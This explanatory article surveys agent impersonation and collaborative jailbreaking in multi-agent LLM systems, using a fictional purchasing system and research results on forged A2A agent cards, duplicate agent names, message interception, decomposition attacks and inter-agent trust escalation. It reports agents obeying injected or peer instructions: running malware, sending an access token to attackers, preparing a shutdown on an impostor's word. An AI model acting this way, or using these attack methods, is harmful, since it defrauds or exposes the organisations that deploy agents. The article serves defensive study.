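# Agent impersonation and collaborative jailbreaking in multi-step LLM agent systems

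## What are agent impersonation and collaborative jailbreaking?

Agent impersonation and collaborative jailbreaking are attacks on systems in which several AI agents work together. In agent impersonation, an attacker poses as one of the system's own agents and so receives the tasks, data and trust meant for the real one. Collaborative jailbreaking is a looser term for cases in which several agents, users, accounts or models together cause behaviour that safety rules forbid. Often no single message looks dangerous. Both attacks exploit the relations between parts of a system, such as which agent takes instructions from which and on what evidence. A safety check that examines one model and one message at a time can therefore miss them.

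Several of the terms date from April 2025, when Microsoft published its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*.

### Agents, tools, memory and orchestrators

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop, with software that turns some of its output into actions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts, and observes the result before planning again. They count a system as an agent only if it has such a loop. They also warn that an agent "plans" only in the sense that its output would pass for planning if a person had written it. Words such as "trust" and "persuade" need the same caution.

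Agents act through tools, which are programs they can call, such as a search engine, a database or a bank's payment interface. An agent reads what a tool returns before taking its next step. Tools make mistakes more dangerous, because a chatbot's wrong sentence usually does harm only if someone believes it, while an agent's may be an instruction to transfer money. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts.

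A model on its own keeps nothing from one task to the next, so developers often give an agent a memory, a store that it writes to and consults later. Agents that use the same store have a shared memory, which works as a communication channel even though they don't send messages through it. Reid and colleagues define a link between two agents as any channel through which one affects the other, which includes shared memory as well as structured calls, messages in ordinary language, and files that both can write to. Two or more linked agents make a multi-agent system. Many of these systems have an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents.

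Suppose a manufacturer uses LLM agents for purchasing. An orchestrator takes requests from staff and directs four agents. The mail agent reads quotes and invoices in the company's inbox, and the research agent looks up suppliers on the web. The compliance agent checks each supplier against the company's rules, and the payment agent can send money from the company's account. When an employee asks for 200 safety helmets, the orchestrator has the mail agent collect quotes and the research agent look into the suppliers. It then passes the best candidate to the compliance agent and, if that agent approves, tells the payment agent to pay. The agents also save notes in a shared memory, for example that one supplier delivered late in March or that another has compliance approval until December.

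The payment agent receives only a short instruction from the orchestrator, and perhaps a note that the compliance agent approved the supplier. It doesn't receive the supplier's website or the original quote. Dividing the work this way saves effort because the payment agent doesn't have to review that material, but it also means that the agent's decision is only as reliable as its evidence of where the note came from. In security engineering, a trust boundary is any point where data or requests pass between parties that should not automatically trust each other. Most designers would put one at the company's inbox. The need for another between the compliance agent and the payment agent is less obvious, and the attacks described below work best where it is missing.

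Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups, and found that organisations rarely connect agents to each other by design. Coding assistants were the main exception, since some of them start several worker agents on parts of a programming job. Customer-service systems sometimes route a query from one agent to a specialist agent, but often only one agent is active at a time. Reid and colleagues also note that different employees' assistants can interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. An organisation may therefore have something close to a multi-agent system without having decided to build one.

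### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters and rules as further safeguards. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines a jailbreak as inducing a model to ignore, circumvent or override these safeguards. The attacker may want text that the model should withhold. MITRE also lists the motive of making the model invoke tools that the attacker has no right to use, which matters more for agents.

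Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to redirect it. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. In indirect injection, the instructions arrive inside material the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a document. For example, a supplier might hide a sentence addressed to the mail agent in a quote. Microsoft calls indirect injection cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA. Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, and the model has no dependable way to tell them apart.

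Memory lets an injected instruction affect an agent after the agent has handled the message that carried it. In a case study for the 2025 taxonomy, Microsoft built an email assistant with a memory and sent it a message that contained, among ordinary business content, an instruction to forward correspondence about internal code to an outside address. The assistant stored the instruction and later acted on it in 40% of the test cases. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. The other attempts failed because the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. When the testers changed its standing instructions so that it always checked, the rate rose above 80%. These percentages are dated, since the underlying model, GPT-4o, came out in 2024. But in June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic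 AI systems* still listed such memory poisoning among the failures that its testers encountered often, commonly in combination with indirect injection.

"Jailbreak" and "prompt injection" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. In a survey of jailbreaking in agentic AI, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish how an attack enters from what the attacker wants to achieve. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy of the model or the agent. Text in a quote that makes the mail agent rank a poor supplier first is only an injection. If the same text gets the payment agent to break a safety rule against paying without compliance approval, the injection is also a jailbreak. Attacks can enter through messages between agents, as well as through user prompts, retrieved documents, memory and tool results.

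### Microsoft's definitions

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses, created the taxonomy, led by Pete Bryan. The team started from failures it had seen in Microsoft's own agents, had other groups in the company vet the list, and interviewed outside practitioners. It separated security failures, meaning a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separated failures that only agentic systems can have from existing ones that agents make worse. It classified agent compromise, agent injection, agent impersonation and multi-agent jailbreaks as new security failures.

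In agent compromise, the attacker targets an agent already in the system and either gives it new instructions or replaces its model with one the attacker controls. In the taxonomy's scenario, a user's jailbreak causes the first agent in a chain to refuse every later request, including legitimate ones.

In agent injection, an attacker adds one or more malicious agents to an existing system. This differs from prompt injection, where the attacker inserts text. Microsoft gives the example of a system whose agents decide by consensus. An attacker adds ten agents instructed to vote the same way, and the vote then nearly always goes that way.

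In the taxonomy, agent impersonation also introduces a new malicious agent, but this one poses as an existing agent and is accepted by the others. For example, an attacker adds an agent named "security_agent" to a system that already has one by that name. When the workflow calls for a security check, it passes the work to the attacker's agent. Microsoft judged the likely impact to be lower than that of agent compromise, but listed exposure of sensitive data and manipulation of workflows among the possible results.

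In a multi-agent jailbreak, the system's own agents produce the jailbreak text. Defenders commonly block jailbreaks by scanning input for known patterns, which works only if the pattern is in the input. The taxonomy describes an attacker who knows a jailbreak text that a filter would catch and works out how the target's agents pass material to one another. The attacker then writes an input that does not contain the full jailbreak text but leads the next-to-last agent to output it. The last agent receives that output and comes under the attacker's control.

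The four are easier to compare if the attacker in each case is a fraudster who wants the purchasing system to pay a sham supplier.

| Failure | What the fraudster does | The system afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | Hides instructions in a quote that take over the compliance agent, which then approves the sham supplier | The same agents as before, one of them following the fraudster's instructions |
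| Agent injection | Adds a new "discount_agent" that recommends the sham supplier for every order | One agent too many, under a name of its own |
| Agent impersonation | Adds a second "compliance_agent", to which the orchestrator sends the supplier for approval | Two agents with one name, and the real one has nothing to do |
| Multi-agent jailbreak | Sends material that looks harmless on arrival but leads the orchestrator to write a forbidden instruction to the payment agent | The same agents as before, and no incoming message that contains the forbidden instruction |

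These categories overlap. By Microsoft's wording, an impersonating agent is also an injected agent, since somebody had to add it, and a multi-agent jailbreak is one way to compromise an agent. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Proof of identity would expose the second "compliance_agent" but would not detect a compromised compliance agent, which can prove its identity. Attackers can also combine impersonation and compromise. In what Microsoft has since named inter-agent trust escalation, a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that it does not have.

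Other papers define impersonation more broadly. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) has a category called trusted agent spoofing, which covers services and tools as well as agents. In its example, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the name of a legitimate database tool, with a higher priority, so that agents call the wrong one. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) groups impersonation with naming attacks, in which an agent treats a similarly named resource as equivalent to the original or better. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, defines impersonation simply as one agent spoofing another's identity. The review adds that agentic systems often infer identity from conversational context and role descriptions, whereas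 traditional distributed systems would require cryptographic proof.

The wider sense seems more useful. Suppose the fraudster adds no agent but gets a message to the payment agent that appears to come from the compliance agent. The payment agent makes the same mistake as in the "security_agent" scenario, for the same reason, so a separate term seems unnecessary. In this wider sense, agent impersonation covers any case in which a system accepts a malicious party as one of its legitimate agents, whether or not that party has registered as an agent.

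### The forms of collaborative jailbreaking

"Collaborative jailbreaking" has no fixed definition, and authors use related terms differently. The main ambiguity is who collaborates. In *JailbreakZoo* (2024), a survey of attacks on language models, "multi-agent-based jailbreaks" are attacks in which several models work together against a target, which can be an ordinary chatbot. One model writes candidate prompts, another assesses how well they worked, and the feedback is used in the next attempt. In Microsoft's multi-agent jailbreak, one human attacker is enough, and the agents all belong to the system under attack. Readers who apply a result from one of these literatures to the other will probably misread it.

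The term covers three rather different things: a jailbreak that forms across the agents of one system; a harmful task that someone divides among users, accounts or models; and one agent persuading another.

The multi-agent jailbreak already described forms across the agents of one system. Each agent does its ordinary job of summarising, translating or passing on messages, and the harmful instruction forms somewhere between them. Checking the system's final answer is a poor safeguard. In experiments with small models, Mia and colleagues found that a filter on the final response could lower the measured success of attacks while planning, memory and tool use remained unsafe. In the purchasing system, the final answer might be a polite confirmation of an order when the money has already gone.

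Dividing a harmful task, usually called a decomposition attack, works on another principle. *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together* (2025) describes a framework in which one component splits a harmful question into harmless-looking parts, another obtains answers to the parts, and a third assembles them. The attack can succeed even if the model that answers makes no mistake, because each request taken alone may be one that it should grant. The parts can also go to different models, or come from different accounts, so that no provider sees the whole. Fraud can work in a similar way. If the manufacturer requires a manager's signature on orders above $10,000, four employees acting together can each order $9,000 worth of parts for the same forbidden machine, and the compliance agent could check every order correctly and still miss the purchase.

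One agent can also persuade another, through one message or a long series of them, to do what its instructions forbid. This requires no hidden fragment or divided task. *Second-order Jailbreaks*, a 2023 workshop paper, set up small networks in which one agent guarded a password and another tried to obtain it. In some networks, the two could communicate only through an intermediary instructed to prevent the leak, but an attacking agent running on an advanced model of the time could still get the password. In the purchasing system, a research agent under a fraudster's influence might repeatedly tell the compliance agent that production will stop unless it grants an exception. The research agent need not lie about its identity, and anyone who reads the log can see the pressure.

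Several malicious agents can also exert that influence together. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, defines this formally. Each agent *i* has a system prompt *p*ᵢ, the standing instructions that its developer wrote. The attacker adds instructions δᵢ to the prompt of each agent in a colluding set *C*, so that these agents run on *p*ᵢ + δᵢ, while the other agents keep their original prompts. The attack succeeds on a given query if the system as a whole takes the action that the attacker wanted, and the attacker aims to maximise the expected success rate over user queries. What the colluding agents write therefore matters only if it changes the system's action, which it may do through agents whose prompts the attacker did not change.

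Real attacks can combine these forms. For example, a person could split a task among several accounts and have each account feed a different agent in the same system, which would make the decomposition attack a multi-agent jailbreak as well. But each form leaves traces in a different place. A defender would look for a multi-agent jailbreak in the internal messages of one system, and for persuasion in the exchange between two agents. A divided task may be visible only by comparing activity across accounts, or across companies that do not share their logs.

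### From forecast to field experience

Microsoft later called the 2025 taxonomy "largely forward-looking", since it drew on interviews, threat modelling (the systematic listing of what could go wrong in a design) and early operational experience. The scenario of the two security agents illustrates a possible failure rather than reporting an incident. The June 2026 revision has a firmer basis because it draws on twelve months of red-team engagements against deployed systems. Microsoft says the findings confirmed some of the earlier predictions and falsified others.

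OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026, led to more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours. Microsoft cites an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities, and reports 336 malicious plugins in the framework's marketplace, including some that posed as trading bots and stole credentials. The revised taxonomy has seven new categories, including inter-agent trust escalation and session context contamination. In the latter, material from early in a session biases later steps without triggering a safety control at any step.

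How often each failure occurs is harder to say, because the announcement of the revision describes frequency in words and gives no counts. Microsoft's testers most consistently exploited ways to bypass human approval, for example by sending people so many requests that they stopped reading them. Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way in, and session context contamination was highly effective and difficult to detect. The recurring patterns in the announcement do not include agent impersonation or, under that name, the multi-agent jailbreak. One possible reason is that testers had few suitable targets, since Reid and colleagues rarely found companies connecting agents on purpose. Attackers may also seldom need to pose as an agent while they can still succeed with a malicious email.

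## How can an attacker pass as a trusted agent?

To pass as a trusted agent, an attacker has to match whatever the system uses to identify the sender of a message. The system may rely on a name, a position in the workflow, a published description, the channel on which the message arrives, or the agent owner's account. These are all proxies for identity, and an attacker can often acquire one without access to the real agent.

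An attacker may need to mislead only the software that delivers messages or only the language model that reads them. The delivery software is ordinary code that has to turn a label such as "compliance_agent" into the address of a running program. The model receives only text, including any text about where the message came from.

### Names and labels

Suppose the orchestrator in the purchasing system keeps a roster of its agents, with a name, a short description and an address for each. A fraudster adds a second "compliance_agent" to the roster, perhaps through a plugin that a developer installs or write access to a configuration file. An employee then orders 200 safety helmets, the fraudster's fake supplier sends a low quote, and the orchestrator calls "compliance_agent" to check the supplier.

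The result depends on how the developer wrote the lookup. If the roster holds one address per name, the newer entry may overwrite the older one, in which case every check goes to the fraudster. If the software searches the list and takes the first match, the agent listed first gets the checks. If the orchestrator's model chooses, it compares the real agent's description with one the fraudster wrote.

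If the request goes to the impostor, it receives the supplier's details, the price and perhaps some internal notes, so the company has lost information before it pays anyone. The impostor returns an approval in the usual format. The orchestrator then saves a note in shared memory that the supplier has compliance approval until December, and tells the payment agent to pay. The real compliance agent receives nothing, so its records contain no error. An auditor who opens the orchestrator's log will see an approval from "compliance_agent", which is the name the impostor used. Deleting the impostor prevents new approvals, but the saved note will keep authorising payments until someone removes it.

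It is unknown how often this kind of impersonation would work in practice, and there seem to be no tests of two agents with the same name. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats in nine categories, one of which is identity and provenance. However, the researchers used a generative model to derive the threats from system designs and had an expert review the output, so the threats listed are only possibilities.

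*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which concerns the labels given to agents. It introduces TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator divides work among four subagents. One subagent has a private harmful goal, and the other three work for the user. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so any damage has to go through a subagent it has authorised. Its roster may label each subagent by the model it runs on, by whether that model is top-tier or cheaper, or by whether it comes from the same model family as the orchestrator. These labels are true in some tasks, and in others the researchers swapped them.

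The orchestrators obtained the harmful subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. In one run, a user wanted to free disk space with a cleaning tool whose script deleted every cache directory. The orchestrator let an outside subagent, labelled as one of its family, run the tool, while the subagent that really belonged to the family only inspected the script. Another subagent checked the work after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

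The label seems to have had much less effect on what the system finally did than on whether it obtained the harmful subagent's response. The share of tasks in which that response governed execution rose by 7 percentage points, from 18.1% to 25.3%, compared with a 49-point rise for obtaining it. Even the larger rise may not be due to the label alone, because in the paired examples that Mao and colleagues give, the set of models behind the four places changes along with the label. Still, the eight orchestrators, which included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, gave weight to an identity claim they could not check.

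### Silent agent substitution

Once a workflow is running, a system may identify an agent only by its place in the workflow, so that any program that answers a call to the compliance step is treated as the compliance agent. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on such systems that they call silent agent substitution. For example, if the compliance agent fails to respond in time, the orchestrator calls the step again without checking that the same program is answering. An attacker who answers the second call takes the agent's place, and the other agents treat the reply as the compliance agent's.

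Bappy and colleagues state the flaw as a missing condition. Let *a*ᵢ be an agent, ρᵢ its position in the workflow, and id(*p*) the agent that the system takes a process *p* to be. A system that bound identity to credentials would follow the rule

id(*p*) = *a*ᵢ if and only if verify(*p*, *a*ᵢ) = 1,

where "verify" is a cryptographic check of a lasting credential that belongs to *a*ᵢ. Without that check, an attacker's process *q* needs only to be in the right place:

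id(*q*) = *a*ᵢ whenever *q* responds at ρᵢ, even though verify(*q*, *a*ᵢ) = 0.

To measure how common silent agent substitution is, Bappy and colleagues examined 147 traces (step-by-step records of agents at work) from a public collection called TRAIL. The agents had been working on general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark or software repairs from SWE-Bench Lite. Human annotators had marked 836 errors in the traces, and Bappy and colleagues classified 131 of them as silent agent substitution. These 131 errors occurred in 77 traces (52.4%), made up of 26 of the 31 SWE-Bench Lite traces (83.9%) and 51 of the 116 GAIA traces (44.0%).

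The 77 traces all record ordinary runs that lacked a check, not attacks. In 45 of them, agents repeated tool calls after an error without verifying that the second call reached the same endpoint as the first. Bappy and colleagues looked for errors that an attacker could induce, so their count measures opportunities for attack. The highest rate came from SWE-Bench, where the runs used a single agent. An attacker might have replaced that agent's tools, but one agent could not have impersonated another.

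All 147 traces had received a perfect security score under TRAIL's own rubric. Bappy and colleagues take this as a sign that automated evaluation overlooks the weakness. They may be right, but nobody attacked these agents, so a simpler explanation is that there were no security failures to find.

The experimenters carried out attacks in a separate simulation. It had ten agents in five layers, starting with an orchestrator and a planner, followed by researchers, an analyst and a coder, and ending with reviewers and a final validator. The experimenters replaced some agents with impostors, in the most severe variant at two of three parallel positions. They counted an attack as successful when later agents accepted the impostor's output and passed it on. This happened in 76% to 78% of runs, depending on the model (GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5). Later stages filtered out some of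 the false material, and impersonation reduced the accuracy of the final answers less than the other three kinds of attack in the simulation. But the system rarely recovered fully. The best recovery rate was 22%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The experimenters put the impostors in place themselves, so these rates apply to an attacker who already holds that position. To take it during a retry, an attacker might need to control a server or the software that routes the calls, and an attacker with that much access may have easier ways to attack the system.

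Bappy and colleagues conclude that the success of such attacks depends far more on the structure of a pipeline than on the choice of model. They support this with a formula for the probability of success that does not include the model. The formula adds little, because it excludes the model by defining success as the failure of a boundary check. The similar rates for the three models are better evidence, although they come from only one pipeline.

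### Agent cards

An orchestrator can use a fixed list of agents if they all belong to its owner, but it needs a way to find agents run by other organisations. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, uses agent cards for this. A card is a structured file that a provider publishes at a standard address on its web domain. It contains the agent's name, a description of its skills in ordinary language, and the address for sending it tasks.

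*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) explains that the orchestrator fetches an agent's card, puts its text into the model's input and decides whether to use the agent, all without human review. An attacker's text therefore reaches the model before the attacker's agent has done anything. The card has an optional field for a digital signature, but a valid signature proves only who published the card, not that its claims are true.

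Suppose the manufacturer replaces its compliance agent with one run by an outside screening firm. The fraudster registers a similar domain name and publishes a near-copy of the firm's card, changing the address where tasks are sent. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) described this attack the month the protocol was released and warned that it could lead to hijacked tasks and stolen data. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues add a worse case, in which the attacker breaks into the real firm's website and replaces the card there. The manufacturer may have vetted the firm and put its domain on an approved list, in which case the fake card would pass the check because it comes from an approved domain.

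*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a genuine card from forgeries. Each trial presented one genuine card and ten altered versions, and the attack succeeded if the agent failed to pick out the genuine one. The attack succeeded in 82.0% of trials in a travel setting, 81.6% in healthcare and 82.8% in finance, averaged over models that included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.

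At these failure rates, the models did somewhat better than guessing, since an agent that picked one of the eleven cards at random would fail 91% of the time. The forgeries followed the protocol's format and differed only slightly from the original, so it is not obvious how the models should have told them apart, and a careful person might have done no better. The test is good evidence that an orchestrator cannot establish who published a card by reading it. It is weaker evidence about how often a forged card would divert a real task, since that depends on how many forgeries the orchestrator finds and whether it already knows the right domain.

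An agent can also mislead a system under its own name by leaving some of its abilities off its card, which Li and colleagues call capability cloaking. None of the tested systems detected the cloaked agent in any trial, and their performance on ordinary tasks fell, for example from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare. In Microsoft's terms, this is closer to agent injection than to impersonation, and verifying the agent's identity would not expose it.

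Other protocols have similar gaps. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) compares A2A with ACP and CORAL. In ACP, signing is again optional, and an attacker can forge registry entries that lack signatures. CORAL's two layers of discovery give partial protection.

Forged cards may still be rare outside the laboratory, because cards of any kind are rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two annotators labelled the cards independently, agreeing on 96.8% of them, and after resolving their disagreements classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, included the claim that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for such tools. This was an attempt to influence the orchestrator's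 choice, but the agent was advertising itself, not posing as another.

The survey could easily have missed impersonation, though. The annotators judged each card by its contents alone, so a faithful copy of an honest card would have looked honest to them. The survey also probed public domains, which excludes cards that companies keep in private registries.

The same limit affects automatic screening. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 60 benign cards from the survey, made ten manipulated versions of each, and had nine language models classify them. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals, while the weakest, Mistral Nemo, caught 33.7%. Most of the manipulations left something odd in the card, such as hidden instructions, boasts about accuracy, or skills that did not fit the agent's stated purpose, but a good forgery of the screening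 firm's card may have nothing wrong except the web address.

### Messages changed in transit

An attacker can also interfere with the messages agents send one another, without changing any agent, name or card. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, call this attack Agent-in-the-Middle. Their attacker can intercept messages to one victim agent and send that agent instructions. The attacker cannot alter the other agents, their tools or the rest of the traffic, and knows the system's task but not how its developers built it. The victim treats the instructions as coming from a trusted agent because they arrive through the same channel as the other agents' messages.

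The attacker uses an LLM agent of its own, which works in rounds. In round *t* this adversarial agent, *A*, receives the intercepted messages *M*ₜ. It assesses how far its previous instruction *I*ₜ₋₁ has advanced the malicious goal *G*, and writes a new instruction:

*I*ₜ = *A*(*I*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *G*)

The victim agent follows the instruction and writes to the other agents as usual, so they receive harmful content from a sender whose identity is genuine.

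He and colleagues tested attacks with two goals. The first was denial of service, which meant making the system refuse its task. The second was to make it behave in a particular way. On multiple-choice questions, it had to move the answer four letters along, for example from A to E. On programming tasks, it had to add a function that scanned the names of a user's files. They connected the agents in several ways: a chain, a tree in which pairs of agents confer and report to a parent, a complete network in which every agent talks to every other, and random links. The table gives success rates in percent for AutoGen, one of the two agent frameworks in the study.

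| Goal and task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, biology questions | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Added function, HumanEval programming tasks | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| Refusal, biology questions | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |

The rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3% across both frameworks and all tasks. The chain did badly because the last agent receives only what the victim passes on. Discussion among the agents helped when the manipulation was easy to notice, such as a wrong answer. It helped much less when the system only had to add a function to an otherwise working program, probably because the other agents had little reason to object.

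In some settings, success depended heavily on which agent the attacker targeted. In the complete network, the success rate for changed biology answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker intercepted messages to the third speaker instead of the second. Later messages are closer to the decision, and fewer agents remain to challenge them. If the same holds for the purchasing system, the messages to the payment agent need the most protection. In the tree, the attack succeeded in 19.5% of cases with mildly persuasive instructions and in 40.7% with the most persuasive ones.

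He and colleagues also attacked two published systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain and has no monitoring, the attack succeeded in at least 75.7% of cases whichever agent was the victim, and in every case in one set of tasks. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases through the chief technology officer or the programmer. ChatDev specifies the goal and expected output of each phase, which He and colleagues think left no opening for the attack outside the coding phase. If they are right, narrow roles limit the damage even when nobody checks the agents' identities.

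The agents in these tests ran mainly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and systems with stronger models resisted better, so the exact rates are out of date. The substitution test by Bappy and colleagues used models from 2025 and a different set-up, but it suggests that agents still tend to accept false content if it arrives in the right place.

He et al. assumed that the attacker could intercept messages, citing eavesdropping techniques from older distributed systems. This is plausible when agents run on different servers, but much less so when they all run inside one program. A2A relies on HTTPS, the web's standard encryption, to keep outsiders from reading or changing messages on the network. HTTPS does not stop a relay that legitimately receives and forwards messages from reading or changing them. With a shared memory, an attacker may not need to intercept anything. If every agent in the purchasing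 system can write to the memory and nothing records who wrote each entry, a compromised research agent can leave an approval there that appears to come from the compliance agent.

### The owner's name and account

Agents also take orders from people, so an attacker can pose as the owner instead of as another agent. The red-teaming study *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested this on Discord, a chat service where users can change their display names but each account keeps the same user ID. A tester took the owner's display name, "Chris", and asked the agent for privileged actions. In the channel where the tester and the agent had already been in contact, the agent noticed that the user ID did not match the owner's and refused.

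The tester then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There the agent could not see the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded. It inferred from the display name and tone that the tester was its owner, and began preparing to shut down the system. The agent had already shown that it could check an ID, so it failed in the second channel because it did not check. *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent has it in every channel. A single case does not show how often this attack would succeed.

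Checking a user ID does not help if the attacker controls the owner's account. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* reports that the threat intelligence team at Okta, an identity management company, simulated this situation by playing an attacker who had taken over the owner's Telegram account. The owner's OpenClaw agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, took orders through the messaging service and had full access to a computer, including the store where Apple devices keep passwords.

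The testers first convinced the agent that its user understood the security risks. They then split the disclosure into steps and reset the agent between them, so that it had no memory of what it had done. The agent eventually sent them an access token through the chat. Every message came from the right account, so a check of the sender would have passed each time.

Both tests depended on a loss of context. On Discord, the agent did not carry its earlier suspicion into a new channel, and in Okta's test a reset erased the agent's knowledge of the previous step. A retry in a workflow creates a similar opening, because the system repeats a step without checking who is there. Jeremy Kirk, a director of the Okta team, told IT Brew that attackers who want to trick agents have to work "long and slow". He advised companies to limit what an agent can reach and to know on whose behalf it is acting.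 Limiting access would have reduced the loss in Okta's test, since the agent could not have disclosed a token it couldn't reach.

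## Why do agents act on harmful requests from other agents?

An agent needs to check both who sent a request (authentication) and whether that sender may ask for that action (authorisation). Okta's testers wrote from the right account, but the agent still should not have sent them an access token.

Caballar and Stryker, in *AIエージェント・プロトコルとは*, IBM's Japanese-language introduction to agent protocols, describe how A2A separates the two. An agent that wants a task done proves its identity, and the agent that will do the task decides which permissions to grant. A company that builds its own multi-agent system has to make the same separation itself. In the purchasing system, for example, an agent could carry out action *a* for sender *s* only if

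genuine(*s*) = 1 and permitted(*s*, *a*) = 1.

An impostor gets around the check on the sender's identity. A real agent passes that check even when its request is harmful, so the request can be stopped only by checking whether the agent is allowed to make it, and many designs may not have that second check.

### The confused deputy and inter-agent trust escalation

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The textbook example is a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler has permission to write to the folder that holds the billing records, but its users do not. A user tells the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Nobody steals the compiler's permissions, and the compiler works as its programmers intended.

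The same thing can happen in the purchasing system:

1. A fraudster sets up a website for a sham supplier and hides instructions to AI agents in it.
2. The research agent reads the site while looking for safety helmets and begins to follow the instructions. It can search the web but cannot send money.
3. The research agent asks the payment agent to send the supplier a $4,000 deposit to reserve stock.
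4. The payment agent checks the sender. The message really does come from the research agent.
5. The payment agent tells the bank to pay. The bank confirms that the payment agent may use the account, and the money goes out.

Both checks gave the right answer, but nobody checked whether the research agent was allowed to order a payment. The bank could not have checked this because it deals only with the payment agent.

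Suppose the company then closes this gap by making the payment agent accept orders only from the orchestrator, which requires approval from the compliance agent. The compromised research agent writes to the orchestrator, claiming that the compliance agent has a backlog and has delegated this week's supplier checks to the research agent, and that the supplier has passed. If the orchestrator accepts this, it records an approval and orders the payment. The payment agent's new rule doesn't block the payment, because the order comes from the orchestrator.

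This is inter-agent trust escalation. The research agent has gained the compliance agent's power by claiming it, although no administrator changed any permissions. Microsoft compares the pattern to the confused deputy, except that natural language, rather than system calls, causes the confusion. That makes it harder to prevent by inspecting messages, since a false claim to a role can be worded in many ways. Microsoft advises that an orchestrator should not grant elevated permissions based on a role that an agent claims for itself, a rule that applies however the claim is worded. The orchestrator could instead look up the research agent's permissions in a list that no agent can edit.

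The two attacks can occur together, but they differ in what the compromised agent has to do. In the deposit example, the research agent did not need to lie about its role, because the payment agent accepted payment orders from any agent in the system. After the company restricted those orders, the research agent had to make a false claim, and the orchestrator became the confused deputy.

### The same command from a user, a document and another agent

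*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) tested whether models that refuse a harmful command will carry it out when another agent asks. The command installed malware that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. An attack counted as successful if the malware ran.

The command reached the model in three ways. In direct injection, the user's request contained it. In poisoned retrieval, the researchers hid it in a document that the agent consulted while answering an innocent question. The peer-request case used the same kind of document, but the agent that read it could call another agent with access to the computer's terminal. In all three cases, the agents had standing instructions to work "efficiently and securely".

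The current version of the paper covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models. Direct injection worked on 17 of them (94.4%), poisoned retrieval on 15 (83.3%) and requests from peer agents on all 18. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the results describe models in use in 2025.

Other publications often report that 82.4% of models ran the malware when a peer agent requested it. That figure comes from the original July 2025 version, which tested 17 models with one malicious prompt and found that 14 ran the malware for a peer. The current version drops one older Llama model and adds GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More importantly, it uses six prompts (two messages, each with three forms of the command) and counts a model as vulnerable if it runs the malware even once.

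The original prompt is one of the six, so a direct comparison is possible. The last two columns in the table below are tallies of the results that Lupinacci and colleagues list for each model and prompt.

| Route | Original version, one prompt | Current version, any of six prompts | Current version, original prompt only | Current version, all 108 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 41.2% | 94.4% | 50% | about 74% |
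| Poisoned retrieval | 52.9% | 83.3% | 50% | about 58% |
| Peer request | 82.4% | 100% | 83.3% | about 81% |

The rate for peer requests barely changed on the original prompt, so the increase to 100% reflects the larger number of attempts per model rather than greater vulnerability. Results from single attempts also seem noisy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B resisted the original prompt from a peer only in the first version, while Magistral Medium and a DeepSeek model resisted it only in the second.

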